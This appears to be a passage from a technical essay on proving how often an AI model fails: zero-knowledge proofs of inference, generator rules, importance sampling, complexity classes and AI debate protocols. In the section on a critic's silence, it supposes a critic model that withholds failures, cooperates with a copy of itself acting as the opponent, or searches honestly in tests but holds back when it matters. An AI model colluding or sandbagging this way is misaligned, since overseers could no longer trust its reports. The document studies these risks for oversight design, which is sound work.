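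### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers

A language model does far more computation than any of these programs. Even if each of seven billion weights required only one step per token, proving a single token at the speed of the OpenSSL proof would take more than 20 years. So researchers have built proof systems specifically for models, which prove that a model with certain weights produced a certain output.

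One of them, zkLLM, is based on sumcheck. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion weights. The proof is 183 kilobytes, and the verifier needs 2.4 seconds to check it. For the 13-billion-weight version, Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds, plus 986 seconds to commit to the weights. They also cite a more general system that takes about 2,650 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B.

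Karvonen and colleagues consider such proofs impractical for everyday use, and cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take 18 days, not counting the commitments. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token. A critic already has the whole answer, and a model can process a finished text in one pass, so a single longer proof might be enough. That proof would also have to cover the random noise used to choose each token.

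A critic also needs far fewer proofs than a company that has to prove every answer. It needs them only for the failing seeds it submits, not for the millions of runs in the search. In the basic hashing protocol, with a gap of a factor of two, the critic submits at most 185 seeds. At 388 seconds each, these would take about 20 hours to prove, and the judge's computer would need about seven minutes to verify the proofs. With a wide gap, one or two proofs are enough. These figures are for models much smaller than today's best, and they don't include the program that recognises the failure.

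The operations that are hardest to write as polynomials take the longest to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates that proving the main operations on a 512-token text takes from 16 seconds for a model with 125 million weights to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. In four models with one to two billion weights, proving the multiplications by the weights takes only 4 to 6 seconds in total, because they are simple arithmetic that suits sumcheck. Softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into proportions, takes 56% to 64% of the proving time.

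Some systems approximate such steps. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) replaces them with lookup tables of 16-bit values. It also splits the model into layers, because even GPT-2 Small, with 124 million weights, would need more than a billion constraints as a single circuit. Each layer has two proofs of about 3.5 kilobytes, and cryptographic fingerprints link them. Because of the approximation, the proof is about a slightly different model. The two sides in a dispute about failures would have to define a failure by the approximated model's output, and a few seeds might fail in one version but not in the other.

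Other proofs are much faster but don't hide anything. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes that the prover commit to every intermediate value of a run and then reveal the values along a randomly chosen path. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, and the judge can check the revealed values in about 12 milliseconds. But these values come from the actual run, so they could give away part of a secret input.

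### Who decides what counts as a failure

All of these systems prove what a model's output was. To prove that the output was a failure, the critic has to add a program that recognises failures, and nobody has an exact one for most of the failures that worry people. The critic could use a trained classifier instead, and prove in zero knowledge that it flags the hidden output. But if the classifier wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never fails will seem to fail at that rate, and the critic could easily prove a failure rate of one in a million. In the ordinary hashing protocol, the judge would look at the submitted case and reject a false alarm, but here the output is hidden, so nobody checks it. The classifier's false alarms would therefore have to be much rarer than the failures the critic claims, and showing this would require people to check a very large number of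 harmless answers.

A program that could tell a workable nerve agent recipe from a useless one would have to contain much of the dangerous knowledge, so the two sides couldn't safely publish it. The critic could keep the program secret as well and commit to it, but then the judge would have to trust whoever wrote it.

It may be simpler to use a different judge: a laboratory that already has permission to handle such material. The laboratory could run the hashing protocol, look at the failing input, and tell everyone else whether the critic won. If the gap between the two claims is wide, it would have to see only one or two dangerous outputs.

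## A rule that generates failures as the proof

A critic who knows why a model fails can often prove that the failure set is large without hashing. The critic gives the judge a rule that turns random choices into failing inputs, and the judge tries it a few times, so nobody has to search for failures. The certificate below is new but built from standard parts.

The proof consists of two short programs. G turns k random bits into an input, and the decoder recovers those bits from the input. The judge draws a random k-bit string r, computes x = G(r), runs the decoder on x and checks once whether x is in the model's failure set. The draw passes if the decoder returns r and the model fails on x.

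Suppose a fraction 1 − ε of all 2^k strings would pass. Two different passing strings can't produce the same input, because the decoder would have to turn that input back into both strings. The passing strings therefore produce (1 − ε)2^k different failing inputs, so |F| ≥ (1 − ε)2^k.

Without the decoder, G could return the same witness every time and pass every check. The judge couldn't rely on noticing repeats, because if G had 2^60 different outputs instead of the 2^100 the critic claimed, the first repeat would typically appear after about a billion draws.

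For the three-bit model, the critic could use the rule "add a 1 to the end". The rule turns two random bits into 001, 011, 101 or 111, and the model fails on all four. The decoder recovers the two random bits by dropping the last bit. The rule misses the fifth failure, 110, which has a different cause, so it proves only that |F| ≥ 4.

The number of checks doesn't depend on k. If the failure set is at most half the claimed size of 2^k, at most half of the strings pass, so seven random draws all pass with probability at most 1/128. An honest critic whose rule works on every string always passes. Seven checks are therefore enough, where the hashing protocol needed up to 185. The rule reduces the critic's work even more. In the earlier example of a model that fails on 2^50 of 2^100 seeds, the search for a failing seed was hopeless. If the failing seeds are those whose first 50 bits have one particular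 value, the critic can write the rule in one line.

The critic has to commit to both programs before the judge makes any random draws. Anyone who distrusts the judge's randomness can then repeat the test with their own, which isn't possible with the record of a hashing protocol. But the certificate reveals much more than a single witness does. A developer can use it to see what to repair, but an attacker can use it to generate failures in large numbers.

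### A template with four slots

Suppose a medical chatbot recommends an ordinary dose of aspirin to people who take warfarin, a blood thinner, even though the combination can cause serious bleeding. The critic submits this template: "My RELATIVE is AGE, weighs WEIGHT kg and takes warfarin. How much aspirin is safe for COMPLAINT?"

| Slot | Choices | Random bits |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | 8 | 3 |
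| Age | 32 | 5 |
| Weight | 64 | 6 |
| Complaint | 16 | 4 |

Eighteen random bits fill the slots, which gives 262,144 different prompts. The decoder reads the four values back from the text. If the judge draws 60 prompts and the chatbot fails on all of them, the judge can be 95% confident that the chatbot fails on at least 95% of the prompts, or about 249,000. If the chatbot fails on 54 of the 60, the bound drops to about 81%, or 212,000. Either way, the test takes the judge about an hour.

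But the critic chose how many values to put in each slot. If the patient's weight doesn't affect the mistake, allowing 128 weights instead of 64 doubles the failure count without revealing anything new about the chatbot. This is the padding problem again, and the judge can avoid it as before, by asking for a failure rate.

### From a count to a failure rate

Let D(x) be the probability that the agreed source produces the input x. The judge records the weight 2^k · D(x) when a draw passes and zero when it doesn't. The weight is the probability that the source produces x divided by the probability that the rule does, which is 1/2^k. Statisticians call this method *importance sampling*.

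The expected weight is the average over all 2^k strings. The factor 2^k cancels, leaving the sum of D(x) over the failing inputs that the rule covers. The decoder ensures that each of these inputs is counted only once, so the sum is the probability that the source produces one of them. This probability can't exceed the total failure rate p.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 fits the aspirin template, with all slot values equally likely. Every passing draw then has a weight of 1/10,000. If all 60 draws pass, the estimated failure rate is one in 10,000. With plain sampling, the judge would need about 30,000 checks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Adding more weights to the template no longer helps the critic, because each prompt counts only by its share of traffic.

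The judge has to know D(x) exactly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* lists this requirement as a drawback of importance sampling over inputs. Nobody knows the probability that a real user will type a given prompt. A template with fixed wording would also get almost no credit, because few people write exactly that sentence, even if many ask the same question in other words. The method is more practical if both sides accept a language model as a simulated user, because they can then compute any prompt's probability by multiplying its token probabilities. If the source is a program with m-bit seeds, the rule can produce seeds instead of prompts, and every passing draw has the weight 2^(k−m).

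### How far luck can inflate the estimate

The estimate is at most p on average, but it can exceed p by chance. Suppose a rule has 16 outputs and the model fails on only one of them, which accounts for the whole failure rate p. A single draw gives an estimate of 16p with probability 1/16, and zero otherwise.

Markov's inequality limits this kind of luck. A quantity that is never negative reaches *a* times its expected value with probability at most 1/*a*, because otherwise those cases alone would contribute more than the expected value. If the judge divides the average weight by 20, the result is a valid lower bound on *p* at least 95% of the time, whatever rule the critic chose.

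Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter (2012), in *Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality*, used the same idea to compute lower bounds on probabilities in networks of linked variables. They credit Gomes and colleagues, who used it in 2007 to count the solutions of logical formulas. The bound is valid for any number of samples, even one. Earlier methods, based on the Chebyshev and Hoeffding inequalities, needed more samples for smaller probabilities, about 10^19 for a probability below 10^-20.

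Dividing by 20 wastes much of the evidence. Gogate and colleagues show that taking the smallest of several independent estimates works better. The judge could split the 60 draws into five groups of 12, compute the average weight in each, and report half of the smallest average. This overstates the rate only if all five averages are more than twice the true rate, which happens at most one time in 32. In the aspirin example, the proven failure rate rises from one in 200,000 to one in 20,000. The gain shrinks when the weights are uneven, because one of the small groups will probably have a low average. An honest critic should therefore write a rule that produces failures in about the same proportions as the source.

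An accurate estimate is harder to get than a lower bound. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers to a fixed prompt from a second model and weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second. This works only if the second model can produce every answer that the original can. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the second model seldom produces some failures that are fairly likely in the original, the weights can become extremely large and the estimate can collapse. A critic who needs only a lower bound can accept this risk, because failures that the rule misses make the claim weaker but not false.

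The second model could serve as the critic's rule. The judge would draw answers from it, check whether they are failures, and weight them the same way. The judge would not need a decoder, because a computer can calculate how likely each model was to produce a given answer.

### A study of failure families

Critics can find such rules only if failures have patterns. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested this with nine templates based on school maths problems, each with about 100,000 versions. They gave each problem to three small models several times and counted a failure when a model's majority answer was wrong. In three cases, more than 80% of a model's failures on a template had the same value in one slot.

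| Model | Value | Share of failures | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 1 cup of water | 86% | Converts cups to teaspoons for no reason |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 2/7 of the golf balls are blue | 82% | Calculates 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | An area of 35 | 81% | Gets 35 × 43 wrong |

These percentages are shares of the failures that fit the pattern. A certificate depends instead on the share of inputs fitting the pattern that are failures, which can be far lower. Suppose a model fails on 50 of 100,000 versions, which is within the range of error rates in the study. If a slot has 20 equally common values and one of them accounts for 82% of the failures, then 41 of the 5,000 versions with that value are failures, so a rule that fixed only this slot would pass less than 1% of the time.

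A narrower rule may do much better. Kim and colleagues measured how unevenly failures spread over the values of each slot, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Gemini's template, the two most uneven slots scored 0.98 and 0.89, and the third only 0.19. This pattern fits a mistake in multiplying two particular numbers. A rule that kept 35 and 43 constant would cover fewer versions but probably pass far more often.

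To find the patterns automatically, the researchers used the *cross-entropy method*. It first draws all slot values with equal probability, then repeatedly raises the probability of values that appear in failures and draws again. After several rounds, most draws come from the failure-prone versions. Because the probability of every version is still known, importance weights can correct the estimate for this uneven sampling. For Gemini's template, uniform sampling would need 156 times as many model runs to reach the same precision. On another template, Kim and colleagues could also distinguish two models with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

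In a dispute, the critic could do all these rounds alone and give the judge the final probabilities as a rule. The judge would then need only a few dozen weighted checks. The method works best on systematic mistakes. For Qwen on one template, the saving grew from a factor of 3.7 with four votes per problem to 16.4 with sixteen, because majority voting removes occasional slips and leaves the mistakes the model keeps making.

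This is encouraging for critics, but the evidence is narrow. The problems came from templates, so any pattern in the slots was easy to express. Kim and colleagues also excluded model-template pairs with too few failures to measure, which are the cases where a critic would most need a rule.

### Failures without a pattern

Some large failure sets have no short rule for generating failures. Suppose the 2^50 failing seeds are chosen at random from the 2^100 possible ones, and consider one fixed rule with M different outputs. There are at most 2^M ways to choose half of the outputs, and the probability that a given half are all failures is at most (2^-50)^(M/2). The probability that at least half of the outputs are failures is therefore at most 2^(−24M). There are 2^s rules of s bits, so almost certainly none of them has failures as at least half of its outputs unless s is at least about 24M.

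If the failures follow no pattern, a rule is not much better than a plain list. A one-megabyte rule (eight million bits) could cover at most about 350,000 failures, and a list of the same length would hold 80,000.

This calculation leaves out rules that run the model themselves, and other kinds of written proof. To cover everything that a critic could send in advance, complexity theorists compare two classes of problems, named after Babai's Merlin and Arthur:

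- In **MA**, Merlin sends a message and Arthur then checks it with random coins. If the claim is true, some message makes Arthur accept with probability at least 2/3. If it is false, every message fails at least 2/3 of the time.
- In **AM**, Arthur tosses the coins first and Merlin replies. If the claim is true, an acceptable reply exists for at least 2/3 of the coin tosses. If it is false, one exists for at most 1/3.

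When a program can recognise failures, a certificate with a rule is an MA proof, and the hashing protocol is an AM proof. *Error-bounded probabilistic computations between MA and AM* (Böhler, Glaßer and Meister, 2002) introduced a third class, SBP, for the problem of telling a large set from one half its size. A problem is in SBP if some count is above a threshold when the answer is yes and below half that threshold when the answer is no (*Complexity Classes of the Week*, 2003). A program must be able to recognise the counted items quickly, and the threshold must be easy to compute. SBP is the only natural class known to lie between MA and AM, according to *The Untold Story of SBP* (Volkovich, 2020).

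SBP contains MA because a random guess can replace Merlin's m-bit message. Arthur first repeats his check until a false claim passes with probability at most 1/2^(m+2), whatever the message. If the claim is true, the guess is a good message with probability at least 1/2^m, so Arthur accepts with probability at least 3/4 × 1/2^m. If the claim is false, he accepts with probability at most 1/4 × 1/2^m. Arthur therefore accepts at least three times as many combinations of message and coins when the claim is true, and telling these two counts apart is an SBP problem. AM contains SBP because Merlin can use hashing to prove that the count is large, as Göös and Watson (2016) note in *Communication Complexity of Set-Disjointness for All Probabilities*.

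So every claim with an MA proof amounts to a claim that some set is large. The converse is false when the set is a black box, because some large sets then have no short proof that the critic can write in advance. Böhler and colleagues showed this by constructing an oracle for which some SBP problems have no MA proof. *QMA Lower Bounds for Approximate Counting* (Kretschmer, 2019) extended the result to quantum proofs, in which the message is a quantum state and Arthur has a quantum computer.

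Aaronson, Kothari and colleagues (2019), in *Quantum Lower Bounds for Approximate Counting via Laurent Polynomials*, worked out how long such a proof must be and how many queries Arthur needs to check it. A set of items from 1 to N has either at least 2w members or at most w, and Arthur can ask whether any given item is in the set. Merlin can list 2w members for Arthur to spot-check. Or Arthur can ignore Merlin and estimate the set's size alone, with about √(N/w) queries on a quantum computer or N/w on an ordinary one. No proof sent in advance does much better than both options, because, up to constant factors, either the message has at least w bits or Arthur makes at least √(N/w) queries.

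Their argument uses two sets instead of one. If a short proof existed that one set is large, Merlin could send two such proofs to show that both sets are large. Replacing Merlin with a random guess, as above, would then give an algorithm that needs no prover. The chance that an algorithm making T queries accepts, averaged over all sets of given sizes, is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the two sizes. This polynomial would have to stay low whenever either set is small and rise when both are large, which requires a degree higher than 2T. A single set wouldn't give a contradiction, because an algorithm that checks one random item accepts twice as often when the set is twice as large.

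Suppose the critic claims 2^50 failures among 2^100 seeds, and the judge must reject the claim if there are only 2^49. Either the message would need to be about 70 terabytes long, or the judge would need to make about 47 million checks, which would take 380 years of full-time work, ignoring constant factors. The hashing protocol avoids both because the critic learns what to look for only after the failure set is fixed.

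These limits apply to black boxes, and debate theory treats human judgment as one. They may not apply when a program can recognise failures. Aaronson and colleagues note that under plausible assumptions, MA, SBP and AM all equal NP. Every large set of such failures would then have a short proof that the judge could check without randomness. In principle, the critic could answer a fixed list of challenges in advance instead of random ones, but finding the answers could still take far too much computing power.

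Interaction is therefore most useful when failures have no pattern but are common enough to find by searching. When they are as rare as 2^50 in 2^100, the critic needs a pattern for either kind of proof.

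## Two debaters who dispute the size of a failure set

A critic can show that a failure set is large by hashing or by submitting a rule. A developer who claims the set is small has no equivalent proof, but may not need one in a debate, because the critic has to show that failures are common and the judge can side with the developer if the critic can't. An opponent who looks for mistakes also does most of the judge's checking, and the dispute sometimes ends without anyone showing a failing input.

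### Why one prover can't show that failures are rare

Suppose a developer argues alone that a model fails on at most one input in a million, and the judge can learn about the failure set only through membership checks. If the model never fails, an honest developer sends some messages, and the judge checks q inputs, finds no failures and accepts. If the model instead fails on two inputs in a million, scattered at random, a dishonest developer can send the same messages, and the judge notices a difference only if one of the q checks finds a failure. Each check has a two in a million chance of finding one, so the judge needs at least 250,000 checks for a 50% chance of noticing. The developer's messages therefore save the judge hardly any work compared with random sampling. This derivation is new but uses the same technique as the earlier argument that a single prover has to show a failure.

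If a program can recognise failures, sumcheck can prove that the set is small, but it takes a round for every bit of the input. Hashing can prove that a set is large in only two messages. Complexity theorists don't expect to find an equally short public-coin proof that a set is small, because a prover could also use it to show that a set is empty, for instance that a logical formula has no solutions. Holenstein and Künzler (2013) recall in *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, would then collapse to its second level. Most researchers consider this unlikely.

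A judge who secretly holds a random member of the set can do better. According to Holenstein and Künzler's *A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities* (2013), Fortnow introduced a protocol in 1987 that proves an upper bound on a set's size. As in the KTH exercise, the prover must identify the verifier's secret member from its label. Aiello and Håstad used the same protocol in 1991. If the set has N members and the labels have m bits, an average of (N − 1)/2^m other members share the secret member's label. Holenstein and Künzler show that the actual number is usually close to this average if the labels of any three inputs are independent, as they are with the hash Ax + b.

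The judge doesn't strictly need private coins, since Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion can make them public. Getting a random failing input is still difficult. Protocols exist for drawing a random member of a set with a prover's help, but in *A constant-round public-coin protocol for sampling with size* both parties start with an estimate of the set's size. The judge needs the random failing input to bound that size, so using this protocol would be circular.

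### When a critic's silence is evidence

In the seed protocol, a full search of the block finds no failure with probability at most 1/8 if the critic is right, and at least 15/16 if the developer is right. If the critic finds no failure in such a search, the odds that the developer is right therefore rise by a factor of at least 7.5.

This assumes that the critic could search the block. Suppose the judge thinks there is only a 50% chance that the critic has enough computing power to run 8.4 million seeds. Then even a critic who is right may return nothing 56% of the time, and the guaranteed factor falls to about 1.7. The critic's silence is not evidence if it certainly can't do the search, as when a model fails on 2^50 of 2^100 seeds and nobody knows the pattern.

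The inference is also wrong if the critic finds a failure but doesn't report it. The critic might withhold the failure because the input is too dangerous to show, or because it and the developer's debater are copies of the same model and cooperate. The judge can test the critic's ability beforehand on models with failures planted at a known rate. This test is weaker evidence that the critic is willing to find and report failures, since it might search honestly in a test and hold back when the result matters.

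### Splitting the set in half

In Irving and colleagues' example of counting primes, Alice states how many lie in each half of a range, and Bob picks the half she has miscounted. The judge can also pick the half at random, without Bob. The rules below are a new derivation from that example:

1. Alice claims that at least K of the n-bit inputs are failures.
2. She says how many of these K start with 0 and how many start with 1. The two numbers must add up to K.
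3. The judge picks one half at random, in proportion to her numbers. Alice splits that half by the next bit, and they continue until one input is left.
4. Alice wins if she gave this input the number 1 and the model fails on it.

For the three-bit model, which fails on 001, 011, 101, 110 and 111, an honest Alice claims five failures and says that two start with 0 and three start with 1. The judge picks 1 with probability 3/5. Alice then says that one failure starts with 10 and two start with 11, and the judge picks 11 with probability 2/3. The judge then chooses between 110 and 111 with equal probability, and so reaches 110 with probability 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/5. The judge reaches each of the other four failures with the same probability.

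The fractions cancel in this way for any claim. Along each path, every number except the first and the last appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator. The judge therefore has probability exactly 1/K of reaching any given input to which Alice would assign the number 1. At most |F| of those inputs are failures, so the judge accepts a claim of K with probability at most |F|/K. Alice can't improve on this by adapting to the judge's choices, because those choices only determine which part she has to split next.

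If Alice claims twice the true size, she wins one run at most half the time, and all seven runs at most once in 128. If she is honest, she always wins. The judge in effect makes seven spot checks on a list of K failures that Alice never has to write out.

Alice does have to know the list well enough to count its parts. This is often easy if she has a rule that describes the failures. If they follow no pattern, an exact count in either half of the 100-bit seeds would take 2^99 model runs, but she may not need an exact count if she claims fewer failures than there are. Suppose 2^80 seeds fail, scattered at random, and Alice claims only 2^79. At each of the first 77 steps, she splits her claim equally between the two halves without running the model. That leaves 2^23 seeds, of which she has claimed that four fail. She runs the model on all 8.4 million and finds eight failures on average. About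 96% of the time she finds at least four, and can then give true answers in the remaining steps.

This works only while the failing seeds are divided roughly equally between the two halves. If every failing seed starts with 0, the judge has a 50% chance of entering the half with no failures at the first split. With a few more such patterns, Alice almost always loses. Hashing doesn't have this weakness, because random labels break up any pattern in the failing seeds.

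### Letting the opponent choose

When Bob picks the half, as in the original example, Alice has to state exact numbers. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two parts is wrong as well. A Bob who can count picks that part every time, until a single input is left with the wrong number. Suppose Alice says that the three-bit model fails on six inputs:

| Part to split | Alice's numbers | True numbers | Bob picks |
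|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 2 and 4 | 2 and 3 | Inputs starting with 1 |
| Inputs starting with 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 | Inputs starting with 10 |
| Inputs starting with 10 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 100 |

The judge checks input 100, finds that the model handles it correctly, and rejects the claim. This takes only one check and requires no random choices and no gap between the claimed size and the true one. The rules work equally well for a developer who says that the failure set is small. If Alice had claimed only four failures, Bob would have led the judge to a failing input that she had assigned the number 0.

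The judge can also accept a true claim without seeing a failure. Suppose Alice truthfully says that five inputs fail and Bob disputes it anyway. If he ends at 000, Alice has given that input the number 0, and the judge confirms that the model handles it. The judge then accepts Alice's claim after checking only that one input. A single prover can't get a human judge to accept the claim this way. The judge's evidence is that Bob, who wanted to win and could count the failures in every part, found no false number.

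But Bob decides where the dispute ends. He could instead deny that 001 is a failure, and the judge would have to read it. So if failing inputs are dangerous, a dishonest opponent can still force the judge to read one.

This debate relativizes because it relies only on the fact that the number of failures in a part is the sum of the numbers in its two halves. This is true of any failure set, even if human verdicts follow no formula. Unlike in sumcheck, the last question is about a real input that a person can judge.

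### Arguments that neither side can take apart

Irving and colleagues assumed debaters who can solve any problem in PSPACE. Such debaters could count 2^99 seeds, but real AI systems can't. Limited computing power also gives a dishonest debater a new strategy, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a number x that is the product of two large secret primes. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers below x into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test whether x is prime and find that it isn't, so both know that one of Alice's statements is false. But to pick the right interval, Bob would have to find a factor, and RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can do that. If Alice makes q intervals at each of d levels, Bob has a 1 in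 q^d chance of reaching the false statement by guessing.

The example applies directly to a failure set. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input is a factor of x other than 1 and x itself. One division can check any input, and everyone knows that failing inputs exist. A developer who claims there are none can still keep splitting the inputs in half, and the critic never knows which half to choose. Barnes found that arguments of this kind also arose naturally in debate experiments.

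### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, prevents obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob can find a wrong step by going through the record, so he needs about as much computing power as an honest Alice. For a computation of T steps, an honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, while the number of questions for the human judge stays constant. An honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

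The most efficient version uses *cross-examination*, in which the judge or a debater can question separate copies of a debater, and the copies can't communicate with each other. This is simple with language models because whoever runs the debate can delete the earlier messages from a model's context.

A debater cannot write out verdicts for all 2^100 seeds, but it can for a random block of them. The next protocol is a new derivation that adds an opponent to the seed protocol. A critic claims that the fraction of seeds that fail is at least 2^-20, and the developer claims it is at most 2^-22, a quarter as large.

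1. The judge sends a random hash with 73-bit labels and a random target. Together they select a block of 2^27 seeds, or about 134 million.
2. The critic runs the model on the whole block and lists 64 failing seeds.
3. The developer either concedes or names a seed on the list that isn't a failure.
4. A computer confirms that the 64 seeds are different and belong to the block. The judge checks the seed that the developer named.

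If the critic is right, the block contains at least 128 failures on average, and by Chebyshev's inequality it contains fewer than 64 at most 1/32 of the time. If the developer is right, the average is at most 32, and the block contains 64 or more at most 1/32 of the time. When the block contains fewer than 64 failures, the critic's list of 64 must include a false entry, which the developer can find by running the model on the listed seeds.

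The judge makes one membership check, and each side has about a 3% chance of losing unfairly. The critic's search is 16 times as large as in the earlier protocol, equivalent to nearly ten hours of OpenRouter's traffic. As before, the judge should count a missing list in the developer's favour only if the critic was able and willing to search.

People don't always agree on whether an answer is a failure. The version of doubly-efficient debate that polls raters requires the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if the probability of every human answer changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result can change by at most K times that amount. The number of ratings grows with K².

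K is very large when failures are rare. In the earlier sampling test with 40 million inputs, the judge accepted about 95% of the time when the failure rate was one in a million and about 2% of the time when it was half that. If raters became stricter, so that their chance of calling a harmless answer a failure rose by one in two million, that alone could raise the probability of acceptance from 2% to 95%. K is therefore at least 1.8 million, and K² is more than three trillion.

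The published formula also has large constants, so even with K = 1 the judge must collect about 20 million ratings to settle one disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the different constants in their computer-checked proof instead. For now, this form of debate suits failures on which people clearly agree.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate doesn't require a complete written argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts as before. Bob, the estimator, only gives a probability that each part is true. Alice then has to pick a part where his probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Her reward is proportional to his error.

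In the factoring example, Bob gives each of the q intervals a 1/q chance of containing the false statement. Any interval Alice picks probably has no factor, so Bob is off by only 1/q. If she splits it the same way, he is off by at most 1/q² in the next round. Alice gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw, because she can't find it either.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't reliably distinguish from the truth. To find them, he has to consult a copy of her a number of times proportional to q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where q is the number of parts she splits her claim into at each step, n is the length of the question, and η is the extra reward she can still get by luck or skill. The factor q · 2^(3q) is 128 for two parts and about 11 billion for ten, so she has to split her claim into only a few parts at each step.

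Her argument must also be *ρ-stable*, meaning that if the true answers to the parts change at random, each with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, even if the changes are coordinated. The first version of the proof, from 2025, defined stability incorrectly, using conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error. The corrected definition, from July 2026, instead limits the overall probability that each answer changes.

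An honest Alice who knows the answers and has a stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however Bob plays. If she is right on only a fraction c of questions, Bob can keep her average reward to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η. Training that rewards Alice for winning therefore pushes her towards correct answers. The difference takes on the order of ρ^d debates to show, compared with q^d when Bob picks parts by guessing.

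Alice may lose with a true claim if she knows only unstable arguments for it, but instability doesn't help her win with a false one. The developer's claim that no part of the input space contains a failure is as unstable as a claim can be, because one bad part among q refutes it. ρ therefore equals q, and the protocol saves nothing. The guarantee is also limited for safety tests because it concerns Alice's average reward over many questions, which doesn't show the judge who is right about a particular model.

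### How many false answers a claim can survive

Li and colleagues prove a guarantee for each question. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true, and a rule agreed in advance combines her answers into a conclusion. Bob can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in her answers. If it isn't, he picks a sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. After d levels, a person checks the one remaining statement.

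Bob measures sensitivity by looking for sensitive blocks, which are sets of answers that would overturn the conclusion if they were all wrong. He gives every answer a nonnegative weight, making the total as small as possible while the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1. This total is the *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ. He then picks one answer at random, where each answer's probability is its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

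Li and colleagues explain this with their majority of scientific papers, and the numbers are almost the same for test cases. Suppose Alice claims that a model fails on most of 99 tests:

- She marks 66 tests as failures. If the model really fails on 49 or fewer, at least 17 of her marks are false. Bob gives each mark a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9, and he picks a false mark at least 26% of the time. For two thirds of a very large number of tests, ρ is 4.
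- She marks 50 tests as failures. A single false mark now overturns the majority, so each mark needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. Bob has to check all 50. If the debaters agreed on a limit of 4, Alice loses at once, even if every mark is correct.

More generally, if Alice marks m failures and needs at least k, then ρ = m/(m − k + 1). When she marks twice as many as she needs, ρ is about 2, whether the model fails on one input in ten or one in a million, because Bob draws only from her marks. The single-prover protocol from Chen and colleagues draws evenly from all the answers, so it needed eight million spot checks in the one-in-a-million case.

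A developer who claims that failures are rare is in a much worse position, because concealed failures are scattered among ordinary inputs, whereas an exaggerated claim leaves many false marks for Bob to hit. Suppose the developer marks one input in two million as a failure, and the claim is false if the true rate is at least one in a million. If the claim is false, at least one in two million of the unmarked inputs is a concealed failure, so ρ is about two million.

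The protocol saves the most checking when a single test is too long to judge at once, such as an agent's work over several hours. Suppose the debaters need three levels, each with 99 sub-claims and a sensitivity of at most 4. If Alice's claim is false, one debate exposes it with probability at least 1/64 (1/4³), and 293 debates expose it with probability at least 99%. Checking everything would mean checking about 970,000 (99³) statements. An honest Alice still has to answer 297 sub-claims in each debate.

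Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it learns about human judgment only by asking questions. Suppose every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final questions are different. Then for any checker that asks m questions, there is a set of answers that would overturn the conclusion if changed, and the checker asks about any of them with probability at most m/ρ^d. If they do change, the checker usually gets the same answers as before. To be right with probability 1 − ε in both cases, it must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. With 50 marks out of 99 and 99% reliability, that is 49 questions.

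The proof treats Bob and the judge as one checker, so the limit also counts verdicts that Bob predicts himself. A person therefore doesn't have to make two million checks when a developer's claim has a sensitivity of two million. If Bob can predict human judgment well, he can go through the inputs himself and bring the judge one failure.

The limit also shows why real debaters cannot count exactly by halves. Alice's total is right only if her counts for both halves are right, which gives a sensitivity of 2 at every level. For 100-bit seeds there are 100 levels, so the required computation scales as 2^100.

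This protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees. Each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does, and Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claim is false. Li and colleagues conclude that any further progress requires giving up the assumption that human judgment is a black box. They doubt that the methods behind sumcheck could help, because a protocol using them would more or less have to read the code that produces a person's judgment.

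### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) measure the judge's effort in bits. The *debate query complexity* of a question is the smallest number of bits that the judge must read, from the input and the debaters' messages, to be sure of the right answer. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, this number is at least log₂ n. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each position based on the bits already read, has at most 2^ℓ positions to choose from, and these must include every input bit.

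The judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, where s is the number of elementary operations in the computation that Alice writes out. The first log₂ s bits give the position of the operation that Bob disputes, and the other three give its result and its two inputs.

If the debaters dispute how many seeds in a block of 2^27 fail, the input is 2^27 verdicts. At about five operations per verdict, the judge reads around 33 bits, compared with a theoretical minimum of 27. Thirty of the bits the judge reads encode the position that Bob gives, so a person has to make at most two membership checks.

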